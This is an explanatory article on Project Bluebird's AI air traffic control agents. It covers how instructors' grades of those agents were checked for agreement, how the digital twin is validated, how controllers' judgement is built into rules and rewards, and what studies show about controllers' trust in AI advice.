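Expert grades are of little use if they depend on which expert gives them. To test whether instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 exercises of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by agents and others by human trainees. At least seven instructors graded each exercise independently. The average Spearman's rho between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W was 0.64.

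Spearman's rho measures how similarly two people rank the same things. It is 1 if their rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When there are no ties, the formula is:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of exercises and d is the difference between the two ranks an exercise receives. Suppose one instructor ranks five exercises A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and another ranks them C, B, A, D, E. A and C each differ by two places, so Σd² is 8 and rho is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6, which is close to the measured average. The instructors agree about which exercise was better in seven of the ten pairs.

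Kendall's W measures agreement across a whole group. It adds up the ranks that each exercise receives from everyone. If the instructors agree, the good exercises collect low totals and the poor ones high totals, and W approaches 1. If they rank at random, the totals come out much alike and W is low. For m instructors:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W adds almost no evidence beyond the average rho, which equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1) when there are no ties. With seven instructors (m = 7) and a W of 0.64, the average rho is 0.58.

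The researchers then randomly shuffled the grades many times, and agreement was clearly higher in the real grades than in the shuffled ones. They also found no appreciable difference in how consistently instructors graded agents and trainees. This matters for the approach because instructors might have struggled to apply an exam designed for humans to software that controls traffic in unfamiliar ways.

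Rank measures ignore consistent differences in strictness. If one instructor always graded one step lower than another, their rankings would match perfectly, although the stricter one might fail many candidates whom the other passed. However, the researchers also calculated a measure that penalises such differences, and they report a similar result.

An agreement of 0.59 is enough to separate good runs from poor ones, particularly when several instructors grade the same run. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k instructors' grades as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one instructor's grade. If r is 0.59, the average has a reliability of about 0.81 with three instructors and 0.91 with seven. A single instructor's grade is much less reliable, so it is a poor basis for choosing between two agents of similar quality.

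In the exam, an instructor reported on each run and one assessor made the final decision. The agreement study covers grades for individual runs, so it does not show whether a second assessor would have reached the same verdict from the same reports. Instructors could also agree and be wrong, because they have learned and taught the same method and could share a mistaken view of an unusual manoeuvre.

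### Does the simulator set the right problems?

NATS's training specialists designed the exam exercises by hand so that particular aircraft come into conflict at particular moments. If aircraft in the digital twin climb or turn a little differently from those in the college's simulator, a conflict might disappear or a new one might arise, and the instructors would then be grading the agent on a different exam from the one the specialists designed.

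To check that the digital twin matched the college's simulator, the researchers fed it the clearances that human trainees had issued in the simulator, at the same moments, and compared the aircraft's positions. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts. Pepper and colleagues found average errors well below both limits in the 31 practice exercises. Carvell and colleagues tested the three exam exercises, using 46 trainee runs, and found average errors of 0.17 to 0.26 miles sideways and 10 to 37 feet vertically. In the least accurate exercise, 92.1% of aircraft stayed within the limits, and the researchers checked the others by hand for conflicts that had appeared or vanished.

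The small average errors and the manual checks make it unlikely that a faulty simulation explains the grades. Staying within the limits would not be enough by itself to show this, because two aircraft that were each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions could turn a 5-mile gap into a collision.

This comparison shows only that the digital twin matches another simulator. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, divide the larger question of whether it matches real airspace into accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how closely the twin's output fits recorded data. Fidelity is how realistic the twin is, including whether it contains everything relevant in enough detail. They set out the evidence needed for each, and state that they do not yet claim to have assured the digital twin for its intended use.

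Controllers can also help with fidelity, since they notice things that comparing flight paths would not reveal. In an earlier trial, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the traffic above it and commented on its work. Marc Thomas of NATS told Karp and Iannotta, writing in Aerospace America, that controllers sometimes object that an aircraft would never have entered at that point, or that a sector is the wrong shape.

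### How much nine half-hour exercises can show

The published grades come from nine runs, three for Falcon and six for Hawk, covering four and a half hours of traffic. An agent that does well in three exercises might still do badly in a fourth. Hawk's progress between January and August is still fairly convincing, because it improved in three competencies at once and the assessor could point to specific changes in its behaviour.

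The researchers describe a single set of three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones in August as in January. By August, its developers had read detailed comments on how it had handled them. Even if the developers never saw the exercises, changes that suited those particular conflicts would have raised Hawk's grades more than its general ability. Testing it on new exercises would show whether this happened.

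The exam's designers also have a stake in the agents. Carvell and colleagues include developers of the agents and the manager of NATS's initial training, and the instructors are also from NATS. The mostly failing grades suggest the assessors were not lenient, but an outside body would need to run the exam before a regulator could rely on it.

Area Basic is also only the beginning of a controller's training. Students who pass it take an advanced course and then complete months of supervised work before they qualify for a real sector. An agent that passed Machine Basic Training would have shown that it can handle the fundamentals in a fictional sector where every agreed exit level is meant to be achievable, but it would not have had to deal with a thunderstorm or an aircraft in distress.

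Leaving out communication makes the exam easier by removing a delay that affects safety. Agents send instructions as text, and the digital twin lets them send several at once. On a real radio frequency, only one person can speak at a time, and each pilot has to repeat the instruction. If each exchange takes eight seconds, the fifth pilot in a queue receives a clearance 32 seconds after the first. That is slightly longer than the delay that contributed to the loss of separation in the head-on climb, and it would occur even if every pilot responded immediately.

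Project Bluebird does not appear to have published a third round of grades by November 2026. Its developers plan to enter Mallard and other agents once the agents are ready. They had also planned a trial for 2026 in which an agent would use live data from London's control centre to direct digital copies of the aircraft while controllers directed the real ones. According to Karp and Iannotta, the team would compare the agent's performance with the controllers'. The trial would use that day's traffic instead of hand-made exercises, but the copies would stop matching the real aircraft as soon as the agent chose a different clearance from the controllers'.

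## How is controllers' judgement turned into better AI?

Hawk, the rule-based agent, received better grades in August 2025 than in January because its developers had read an assessor's comments and rewritten some of its rules. Written criticism is one way to build controllers' judgement into software. Developers can also interview controllers, set limits that an optimiser may not break, learn from recordings of past traffic, or write a numerical reward that stands in for an instructor's opinion. These methods take very different amounts of expert time, and each leaves out some of what the expert knows.

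### Turning interviews into rules

A developer has to express an expert's interview explanation as a condition and an action to turn it into a rule for an agent such as Hawk. In Hawk's technique for exchanging levels, the condition is that each aircraft needs to pass through the other's level, and the action is to turn both aside first.

Interviews capture techniques that experts can put into words, including some for rare situations. But the interviews take many hours, and experts tend to leave out what they do without thinking. A controller may explain when to turn an aircraft off its route but not when to let it return. An omission like this might explain why Hawk kept AKK8 on a heading for no reason the watching controllers could see, though Procter and colleagues don't establish the cause.

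Rules also need exact numbers, which experts rarely give. Controllers dismissed the 12-knot catch-up that Hawk treated as significant, but a developer can't just make Hawk ignore anything below 12 knots. If the aircraft are 10 miles apart and will leave the sector in 15 minutes, the gap shrinks to 5 miles in that time only if the second aircraft is at least 20 knots faster. If they start 7 miles apart, 8 knots is enough. The rule should therefore compare the time until the gap shrinks to 5 miles with the time left in the sector. The controllers' remark revealed a fault in Hawk, but the developers still had to work out the general rule.

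### How criticism changed Hawk

In January the assessor complained about missed exit levels and short-sighted plans, among other things. According to Carvell and colleagues, the developers responded by giving more priority to reaching exit levels efficiently. They also changed Hawk's logic to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August the assessor was satisfied with the exit levels and the planning, and credited Hawk with "a consistent method of operation".

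The two changes may have helped each other. Suppose an aircraft flying at 480 knots has to descend 10,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, which takes five minutes, or 40 miles. If traffic below keeps it level until it is 25 miles from the boundary, it will arrive 3,750 feet too high. A rule that starts every descent earlier wouldn't help, because the traffic would still be in the way, but finding the conflict earlier might. The developers tested both changes together, so the grades don't show how much each contributed.

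This method takes little of the experts' time. Each round took three half-hour runs, plus the time to write and read the reports. The comments can also suggest a remedy, as when the assessor mentioned sending the high aircraft round in a circle. But they usually describe what went wrong on the display, and developers have to guess which part of the program caused it.

A new rule may also not be enough to address some criticisms. Hawk still failed on Safety in August, and an agent that doesn't plan beyond its next clearance can hardly allow for a slow pilot or a poor climb. Its developers could widen the margins in its rules, but that might make it even more cautious about harmless traffic.

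### Limits that an optimiser may not break

Falcon, the optimising agent, keeps varying its plans to find better ones. Expert judgement defines what counts as better and which plans Falcon must never accept.

Falcon's agreed exit level is a constraint, a limit that can't be broken to save fuel. Setting it took almost no expert time and was enough for full marks in Coordination. Constraints work well for standards that have a number and a yes-or-no answer, but poorly for orderliness, which controllers recognise but can't easily define.

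A strict constraint can also leave no acceptable plan. If a storm blocks the descent, a human controller can phone the next sector and agree another level. An optimiser that must meet the original level can't do this unless its developers provide the option. The trainee exam doesn't test for this problem, because its exit levels are all meant to be achievable.

### Learning from recorded traffic

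NATS has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including controllers' clearances and each aircraft's position about every six seconds. It gave Project Bluebird's developers access to ten million records. Richard Cannon of NATS told Karp and Iannotta that some developers want to use much of this data, while others have found methods that need only half a million flights.

Recordings take almost no extra time from controllers, who have already done the work. They show which clearances controllers gave in real traffic, but not why they gave them or which alternatives they rejected. If a controller left an aircraft level for four minutes, the cause may have been other traffic or a long telephone call. Software that imitated the recording might learn to wait in both cases. Recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from the software's own mistakes, because competent controllers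 seldom let traffic get into the situations those mistakes create.

Experts can add the missing judgement by labelling examples, but this is slow. When at least seven instructors graded each of 19 half-hour exercises, they spent at least 66 hours watching in total. The 19 exercises were enough to measure whether the instructors agreed, but are very few for training a model.

Collecting labels during live operation could take less effort. Pham, Ali and colleagues propose in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that controllers keep the final decision and that the AI learn from logs of their decisions and corrections. This concept is untested. A rejection would also be an ambiguous label, since the controller might have refused a good climb because of radio information the AI didn't have. The log would need to include reasons, which a busy controller may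 not have time to record.

### How the digital twin learns to fly aircraft

Recordings are a better guide to how aircraft move than to how controllers think. Project Bluebird uses recordings to make the aircraft in its digital twin behave realistically.

The standard industry model calculates climbs and descents from physics, using fixed speed, thrust and drag settings for each type of aircraft. Two aircraft of the same type therefore climb identically in the same conditions, which real ones don't. Pepper and colleagues replaced the fixed settings with ones learned from past flights, in four steps:

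1. They draw curves for each recorded flight, such as its speed at each height.
2. They calculate the average curve and the few most common ways in which flights differ from it. One might be flying faster throughout. If each point on that pattern adds 10 knots, a flight that scores 1.5 is 15 knots faster than average. A few such scores describe a whole flight.
3. They fit a combination of overlapping bell curves to the scores, so that the model can represent distinct groups, such as airlines with different procedures.
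4. They draw new scores at random, rebuild the curves, and put them through the physics equations, which keep the resulting flight physically plausible.

The result is a plausible climb or descent that no aircraft has flown. To check the method, the researchers compared generated Boeing 737-800 descents with real ones kept out of the training data. They sorted the real and generated times to the bottom of descent from shortest to longest and paired them in that order. The paired times differed by 32 seconds on average. The model doesn't yet learn from an individual aircraft's live radar track, whereas a controller who sees an aircraft climbing unusually fast can use that straight away, as IVB995's controller did.

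This variety matters for agents that learn, because if every climb were identical, an agent could learn to pass aircraft 5.1 miles apart because that always worked in training. The twin can also make simulated pilots respond late or misunderstand a clearance. It gives agents a wind forecast but moves the aircraft with a "true" wind that the agents can't see.

### Watching, taking over and replaying

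A user chooses which sectors in the twin to simulate and lets an agent control the aircraft there. Traffic elsewhere follows recorded or live data, so it can't react to what the agent does. A person can control a neighbouring sector at the same time, which makes the exchange between sectors more realistic.

Controllers see a radar display and flight strips similar to their own. They can also inspect the agent's planned manoeuvres if the agent makes them available. An instructor who doubts a planned climb can take control of that aircraft, keep it level, and see how the agent handles the rest of the traffic. The twin logs everything, so the instructor can later replay the moment for the developers instead of describing it from memory.

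Developers can also generate new traffic by setting its density, the angles at which aircraft meet, the weather and the conditions at the sector's edges. A stored number, called a seed, lets them recreate exactly the same random traffic later. If an instructor criticises a late climb beneath a crossing aircraft, the developers could generate a thousand variations of that encounter and check whether their correction works in all of them, rather than only in the exercise the instructor watched. Developers still have to set up emergencies, such as a radio failure or a loss of cabin pressure, by hand.

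Outside researchers can now use *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, which includes tools for training one agent or several. The project planned to leave proprietary and licensed parts out of the public release.

### Writing a reward that stands in for an instructor

A reinforcement learning agent makes far more attempts than instructors could grade. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to guide two aircraft through an invented sector and keep them apart. Training took 32 million six-second steps, or about 53,000 hours of simulated traffic. An instructor watching for 1,500 hours a year would need more than 35 years to watch it all. The researchers therefore wrote formulas to score each step.

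The safety formula looks at how close the two aircraft are predicted to come on their present paths:

safety score = (d/150 − 1) × e^(−(s/5)²)

Here d is the distance between the aircraft now and s is the closest predicted distance, both in nautical miles. The formula applies while d is below 150. If the aircraft are 60 miles apart and on course to collide, the score is −0.6. It is −0.22 if they will pass 5 miles apart and −0.01 if they will pass 10 miles apart. The agent loses points for leaving aircraft on converging paths long before they lose separation, which brings the formula closer to the instructors' idea of ensured separation. The researchers criticise an earlier system that penalised only actual losses of separation, because an agent could then learn plans that controllers would judge extremely unsafe.

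The penalty formula for instructions had an unexpected benefit, because it led the agent to issue them in bursts that could be merged. In a simpler task that involved only following routes, an agent with no penalty for instructions issued an average of 113 in half an hour to two aircraft. A penalty that faded over the minute after each instruction reduced this to 14.5. Before weighting, the penalty was 11 points for two instructions a minute apart but only 6.5 for two in successive steps, so the agent learned to issue bursts, such as "turn right 10 degrees" seven times in a row. The researchers added a step that merges such a burst into a single "turn right 70 degrees", and the average fell to 7.2.

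Keeping the aircraft apart was much harder. The agent lost separation once in 100 test runs. Even with merging, it issued an average of 81 instructions per run, or about one every 22 seconds. A controller could hardly use an agent that issued so many instructions for two aircraft.

The researchers chose the weights in these formulas by testing different combinations against their own criteria for success. In their paper on the trainee exam, Carvell and colleagues plan to go further and adjust the rewards until experts approve of how the resulting agents behave.

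### How one verdict changes the weights

A small invented example shows what this adjustment involves. Aircraft P is at flight level 340 and has to leave the sector at level 360. Aircraft Q will cross its path at level 360, close to the boundary. An agent scores each plan as follows:

score = 2M − 10E − D − N

M is the separation margin, the number of miles by which the predicted closest distance exceeds the 5-mile minimum. It is capped at 5, and a plan that always keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically gets the full 5. E is the error in the exit level in thousands of feet, D is the extra distance in miles, and N is the number of instructions.

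| Plan for P | M | E | D | N | Original score | Weight of M raised to 3 | Weight of E also raised to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 360 now, passing 5.5 miles from Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn behind Q, climb, then rejoin the route, passing 9 miles from Q | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | −2 | 2 | **2** |
| Climb only to 350 and leave the sector there | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | **4** | −1 |

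The original weights look sensible, but they favour the immediate climb, which an instructor would reject because the margin is only half a mile. If the aircraft cross at right angles at 480 knots, a timing error of about five seconds can use up that margin.

Suppose the instructor prefers the turn behind Q. The turn scores better than the immediate climb only if the weight of M is above 2.57, so the developers raise it to 3. But the plan that stops at level 350 now scores better than both. The instructor rejects that plan too, because it delivers P at the wrong level when a safe alternative exists. The developers can raise the weight of E above 12, or make the exit level a constraint as Falcon's developers did.

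The developers can't tell from the instructor's choice alone which weight was wrong. Halving the weight of extra distance would also have put the turn first, but the agent would then add nearly two miles to a flight to save one instruction, instead of one mile, and nobody had asked for that change. A written comment that separation wasn't ensured points to the margin. Detailed reports are therefore much more useful for this work than grades alone.

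Even the corrected score has no term for a pilot who responds late. An agent trained on it could find another plan that scores well but that an instructor would reject for a reason the formula omits. The developers would have to retrain the agent with the new weights, then ask instructors to watch it in traffic that wasn't used to set those weights.

### Mallard simulates before it acts

Pepper and colleagues report five mature agents built with the twin, using rules, search, optimisation and reinforcement learning. Mallard, still in development, addresses Hawk's remaining weakness by simulating each solution before giving any instructions.

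Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side. If two aircraft approach head-on, each can move to the lane on its right, so that their lanes are 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each within a mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them. If radio contact fails, they continue along known lanes rather than on headings that might take them out of the sector.

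Kent and colleagues divide conflicts into 36 classes according to whether the aircraft are climbing, level or descending, the angle at which they meet, and which is faster. Experts helped draw up a ranked list of solutions for each class. Mallard starts with the most efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates up to an hour ahead. It takes the earliest conflict, tries the first solution on the list, and simulates the whole sector again. If this creates another conflict, it tries to solve that one too. After three unsuccessful changes in a row, it goes back and tries the next option. If nothing works, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Its designers count this as a failure.

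Mallard accepts the first safe plan it finds, so its choice depends on the order of the list. The general list puts a descent before a climb, so if a descent solves the conflict, Mallard never checks whether a climb would have used less fuel.

In walkthroughs with Kent's team, controllers and instructors found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar, and their comments led to changes in the rankings. The team has so far tested Mallard on only a few of the training exercises. They plan to run it on all of them, have instructors assess it, and compare its solutions with those of human controllers in the same traffic. They also propose having controllers watch it and either accept each solution or offer another. Because Mallard shows how it classified the conflict and which solution it chose, a controller can say which step was wrong, something Hawk's developers had to work out for themselves.

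Large language models have a smaller role in these papers. They turn written descriptions into training scenarios but don't control aircraft. Other researchers are evaluating them for control, as in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026). According to Keane and colleagues, Project Bluebird aims to run trials in which several agents control neighbouring real-world sectors. Those trials could test the negotiation between sectors that the trainee exam leaves out.

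### Does copying controllers limit AI to human habits?

If experts supply an agent's rules, rank its solutions and set its rewards, the agent may never do better than a good controller. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that Mallard uses only the types of manoeuvre in its library. Reinforcement learning could find new types, just as programs that learned to play Go found new moves.

Some of controllers' habits exist because of human limits. Slowing an aircraft by 10 knots for 15 minutes puts it 2.5 nautical miles behind where it would have been, which may be enough to prevent a conflict without a turn. A controller with 15 other aircraft to watch may still prefer a turn, because it resolves the conflict sooner and leaves less to remember. Software could keep track of many small speed changes at once, but pilots would still have to carry them out, and each instruction given by voice takes up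 radio time.

Supporters of starting with human methods can reply that an agent should master the basics first, and that developers can test departures from them later. This order is sound. Falcon often chose unfamiliar paths, but these were of little use while it also failed to ensure separation.

The reply depends on developers still being able to try unusual plans. If they tune a reward until instructors like every plan, they may train out good unusual plans before anyone examines them. Asking controllers for alternatives will add only what controllers already do to Mallard's library. To find other plans, developers could separate objections about safety from objections about style, keep the safety requirements fixed, and let an optimiser such as Falcon search with fewer restrictions on style. They could then test its best plans in the twin, with pilots who respond slowly and aircraft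 that climb poorly, and have instructors judge whether any belong in the library.

Nobody has shown how much such plans would save. The published exam results give grades for Falcon but don't compare its fuel use or distances with those of human trainees in the same exercises. If the savings were small, limiting agents to human methods would sacrifice little efficiency.

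## Does building AI together with controllers earn their trust?

Controllers who help build an AI may come to trust it, but none of the studies described here tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from observational studies of how controllers learn to trust their existing colleagues and tools, and from experiments that measured when controllers accept a machine's advice.

### How controllers learn whom and what to trust

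Procter and Rouncefield observed UK operations rooms and found that controllers keep adjusting how far they trust one another. They leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know well, and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster and with less fuel, but they spell out their intentions and work more formally with someone who has only recently qualified. They can still work safely with a near-stranger, because they trust the training and sector validation that person has passed.

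Controllers treat tools in much the same way. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research, draws on conversations of about an hour each with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. One controller described a tool that warned of possible conflicts whenever an aircraft was due to climb. At least half of the warnings were false, and controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", and that being caught out had taught them when to be careful with the rest.

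These remarks are impressions, possibly of different tools, but both could be true of the same tool. Suppose a tool examines 250 pairs of aircraft, of which 25 will conflict, and flags 50 pairs, including all 25. It is right about 225 pairs, or 90%, but half of its warnings are false. A controller therefore needs to know which kinds of output tend to be wrong, and cannot learn this from an overall accuracy figure.

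Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is dependable the tool's "trust contours". Controllers build it from times when the tool surprised them, from understanding how it works, and from swapping tips with colleagues. Each watch has its own habits, so one may rely on a function that another ignores. The interviews do not show how often controllers are right to ignore a warning, because a controller who wrongly dismissed one may never have found out.

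Learning an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses would be harder. Controllers never see how a climb they rejected would have turned out, and when they accept an unsafe one, it usually succeeds because most pilots respond promptly. Controllers who help develop the agent could see such a climb fail, because developers can replay it in a simulator with a slow pilot. If involvement does improve controllers' trust, this is one plausible reason.

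### What building together involves

IFATCA lists five roles for controllers in developing an AI tool: setting out what users need, defining the training required before the tool arrives, taking part in the risk assessment, validating the system, and giving feedback as it develops further. It complains that controllers often join only at the simulation stage, which is too late for at least the first of these roles.

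When controllers join a project determines what they can still change. IFATCA wants providers to ask, before anything is built, whether they are solving the right problem with the right tool, how they will deal with surprises the technology causes, and whether the aim is more safety, more capacity or both. Suppose controllers in a busy sector spend most of their time on telephone calls with the next sector. A tool that proposes headings would not help much, however well it worked. If controllers first see the tool in a simulator, they can still ask for clearer symbols, but the provider has already spent its money on a tool that doesn't reduce the calls.

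The European project HAIKU shows what developers can learn by involving controllers earlier. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's assistant for tower controllers at single-runway airports. The assistant numbers the aircraft in the order they should use the runway. If a departure is due to go between two arrivals but the second arrival speeds up and makes the gap too short, the assistant moves the departure behind that arrival.

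A designer, a user, an AI developer and a human factors specialist reviewed the assistant together, using a list of 160 questions. They noted that some people who tried it had missed the arrows marking a change of order and had found parts of the explanations unclear. They also discussed what would happen if a flying-school aircraft appeared unannounced. The assistant would not include it in the order, so the controller would have to add it by hand and the assistant would have to adapt. If one controller replaced another while the order was changing, the new controller would need to understand the change immediately, so the reviewers called for a short briefing on the assistant in the handover checklist.

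Each analysis took one to five days, a small effort compared with discovering the missed arrows in a working tower. But Kirwan and colleagues did not compare the result with a design made without users, so nobody can tell how many of these faults a good specialist would have found alone. They also did not measure whether taking part changed anyone's trust.

### A hidden person plays the AI

Controllers cannot easily say how they would work with a tool that does not exist. Wizard-of-Oz prototyping lets them try a tool before anyone has written its software. The controller uses what looks like a working system, while a hidden person decides what it displays.

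NATS and the University of York are applying the method to air traffic control. According to York's project description, *Wizard of Oz prototyping for automated decision-making tools in air traffic control*, the usual safety tests need special facilities and skilled staff, and the project aims to find problems earlier and more cheaply. The team interviewed controllers about their present work, turned the answers into requirements, and then held workshops on situations that might arise with an automated decision-making tool. The next step was to let controllers try paper and digital prototypes. The project description gives no test results.

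In such a test, the hidden person might see the same traffic as the controller and send the message "IVB995: climb to level 340". The researchers could test whether the controller notices it during a telephone call and whether a line on the radar display works better than text, then change the design that afternoon. They could also script a dangerous proposal and see how the controller responds.

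The method tests the display and the controller's new role, but not the AI. A hidden person who knows air traffic control will make sensible proposals and human mistakes, whereas software may fail in ways no person would. Any trust controllers develop in the prototype is trust in the person behind it, and they would have to develop it again with the real system.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

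An older series of experiments used a similar deception to study why controllers refuse advice. The experiments were based on the idea, described in Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017), that controllers may reject a system partly because it solves problems differently from them. Strategic conformance is how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches the individual user's.

In the first project, MUFASA, researchers recorded 16 controllers solving conflicts, then disguised the traffic and presented each controller's own solutions as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that did not match their style, and responded to it faster. But they still rejected their own solutions 61 of 256 times, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

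Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tried to find out why. They thought controllers might be inconsistent, be prejudiced against machines, or not have understood the advice as displayed. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved the same right-angle conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic. Two weeks later they faced it again, with advice that matched either their own style or a colleague's different but acceptable one.

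Whether a controller was consistent depended on what counted as the same solution. Turning aircraft A behind aircraft B has the same effect as turning B in front of A, but it is a different instruction to a different pilot. Ten of the 14 controllers chose the same solution all four times by at least one definition. Inconsistency is therefore a plausible reason for some of the refusals in MUFASA, though the experiment could not confirm it.

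The trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of matching advice (77.8%) and 12 of 18 pieces of other advice (66.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces, whatever the style. They also rated solutions labelled as a human's slightly safer than equivalent ones labelled as a machine's, although the label hardly affected what they accepted.

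Two of six respondents said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one commented that they "had no reason to distrust" it. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always solve the conflict. A controller who believed this had little reason to check the advice, so the 95% acceptance rate reflects the instructions more than trust.

### Personal advice and explained advice

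The largest of these experiments, part of the European project MAHALO, varied how personalized the advice was and how much the system explained. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts unaided. Four to six weeks later they supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and proposed headings for two of the same conflicts.

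The advice followed the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or an optimiser that ignored both. It appeared with one of three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the new heading, the next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations for both conflicts, 18 runs in total, and could accept, adjust or replace the advice.

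| Site and angle of conflict | Passing distance the optimiser aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

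Personal advice did not come first everywhere, so it was not simply more acceptable. One reason is that it was not very personal. The team had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so it worked out each one's habits from six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimiser also behaved differently at the two sites. In Italy it gave advice early and proposed small turns, while in Sweden it waited longer and kept aircraft more than 10 miles apart, twice the usual minimum.

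The researchers then compared controllers whose usual margins were close to the optimiser's with those whose margins were further from it. For the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller with close margins left the passing distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. Across both sites, 11 such differences were statistically significant, and ten of them favoured the controllers with close margins. Seven measures, three levels of explanation, two conflicts and two sites allow 84 comparisons, so about four would be significant by chance. The overall pattern is probably real, though any one of the differences could be due to chance.

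Westin and colleagues' results support the claim that controllers prefer advice that leaves about as much space between aircraft as they would. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. A designer could still use the finding by letting controllers set their preferred margin, above the legal minimum, without having to imitate everything else they do.

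### Why explanations did not increase acceptance

More explanation did not make MAHALO's controllers more willing to accept advice overall, and in some cases they agreed with it less. The researchers had expected the opposite. They reason that a controller who can see that the system is aiming for 10.7 miles can also see that this is more than they want.

That would make the explanation a success even though it lowered acceptance, because an explanation is meant to help the controller judge whether the advice suits the situation, and sometimes it does not. Developers who chose their displays by acceptance rate would have removed the information that let controllers disagree with the advice.

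Other studies have found that controllers preferred advice with no explanation. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, suspected that designers had been explaining things controllers did not need to know. They interviewed eight controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each, and asked about 11 situations in which an AI might advise them.

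All eight wanted explanations to help them write reports afterwards. Six wanted to know why an AI had treated two similar conflicts differently, though two of the eight said this could wait until after the shift. When the advice matched their own view, all eight would accept it and seven needed no explanation. When they doubted the system because it was new to them, five thought an explanation unnecessary, one of them because they would distrust the explanation too. Several asked for a display they could call up on demand, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic.

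These answers came from a small group and concerned imagined situations, but they suggest that an explanation cannot create trust by itself. Explanations can also lead people to trust an AI too much. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people found an AI more trustworthy when it seemed easier to understand, whichever method of explanation it used. A fluent explanation might therefore make a controller less likely to question a bad clearance, even if the explanation's level of detail suited the situation, as EASA asks.

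### Acceptance is not calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a tool as much as its reliability in a given situation warrants, which an acceptance rate alone cannot measure. Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, ten of which are unsafe. One controller accepts 95 of them, including seven unsafe ones. Another accepts 84, including two unsafe ones. The second controller is far better at telling when to rely on the AI, although they refuse eight good proposals and the first refuses only two.

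Neither the Swedish study nor MAHALO deliberately included unsafe advice. Refusals in both therefore mostly reflect preference, and neither experiment shows whether controllers would have relied less on the system where it was less reliable. Westin and colleagues recognise that matching a controller's style is not evidence of a decision's quality.

The field's language can hide the difference between agreeing with the controller and being right. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a paper from MAHALO, sorts AI into four types. It calls an AI "stupid" if it acts differently from the controller without a clear reason, and "perfect" if it acts the same way for a clear reason, because such an AI is "doing the right thing". But an AI that made the same mistake as the controller and clearly explained why would also count as perfect.

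MAHALO's controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its output without inspecting it first, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The project's coordinator, Stefano Bonelli, takes this as a reason to involve users in development. His inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, since the controllers supplied examples of their work and had no reported say in what the system was for.

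### Better tools, or readier users?

Involving controllers could help in two ways, which a provider might easily confuse. Controllers may improve the tool, as the HAIKU reviewers probably did. They may also accept a tool more readily, even if it is no better, because they helped to make it, know the developers, or feel that somebody listened. This greater acceptance is useful if controllers would otherwise ignore a good tool, but dangerous if it makes them less critical of a bad one.

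A study could separate these effects. One team would build a tool with controllers, and a second team with the same budget, data and time would build one without them. Researchers would randomly choose which volunteers helped build the first tool, so that enthusiasm for AI did not determine who took part.

To find out whether involving controllers had improved the tool, researchers would have controllers who had helped build neither tool use both in the same simulated traffic. Assessors who did not know which tool was which would grade the results. If the jointly built tool did better, involvement had improved it, since these controllers would have no personal attachment to it.

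The researchers would show the same proposals from the tool, some of them unsafe, to controllers who helped build it and those who didn't. If the helpers accepted more of both the good and the unsafe proposals, taking part would only have made them more willing to accept what the tool proposed. If they accepted more of the good proposals and fewer of the unsafe ones, they would have learned where the tool was reliable. Helpers could give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust in both cases.

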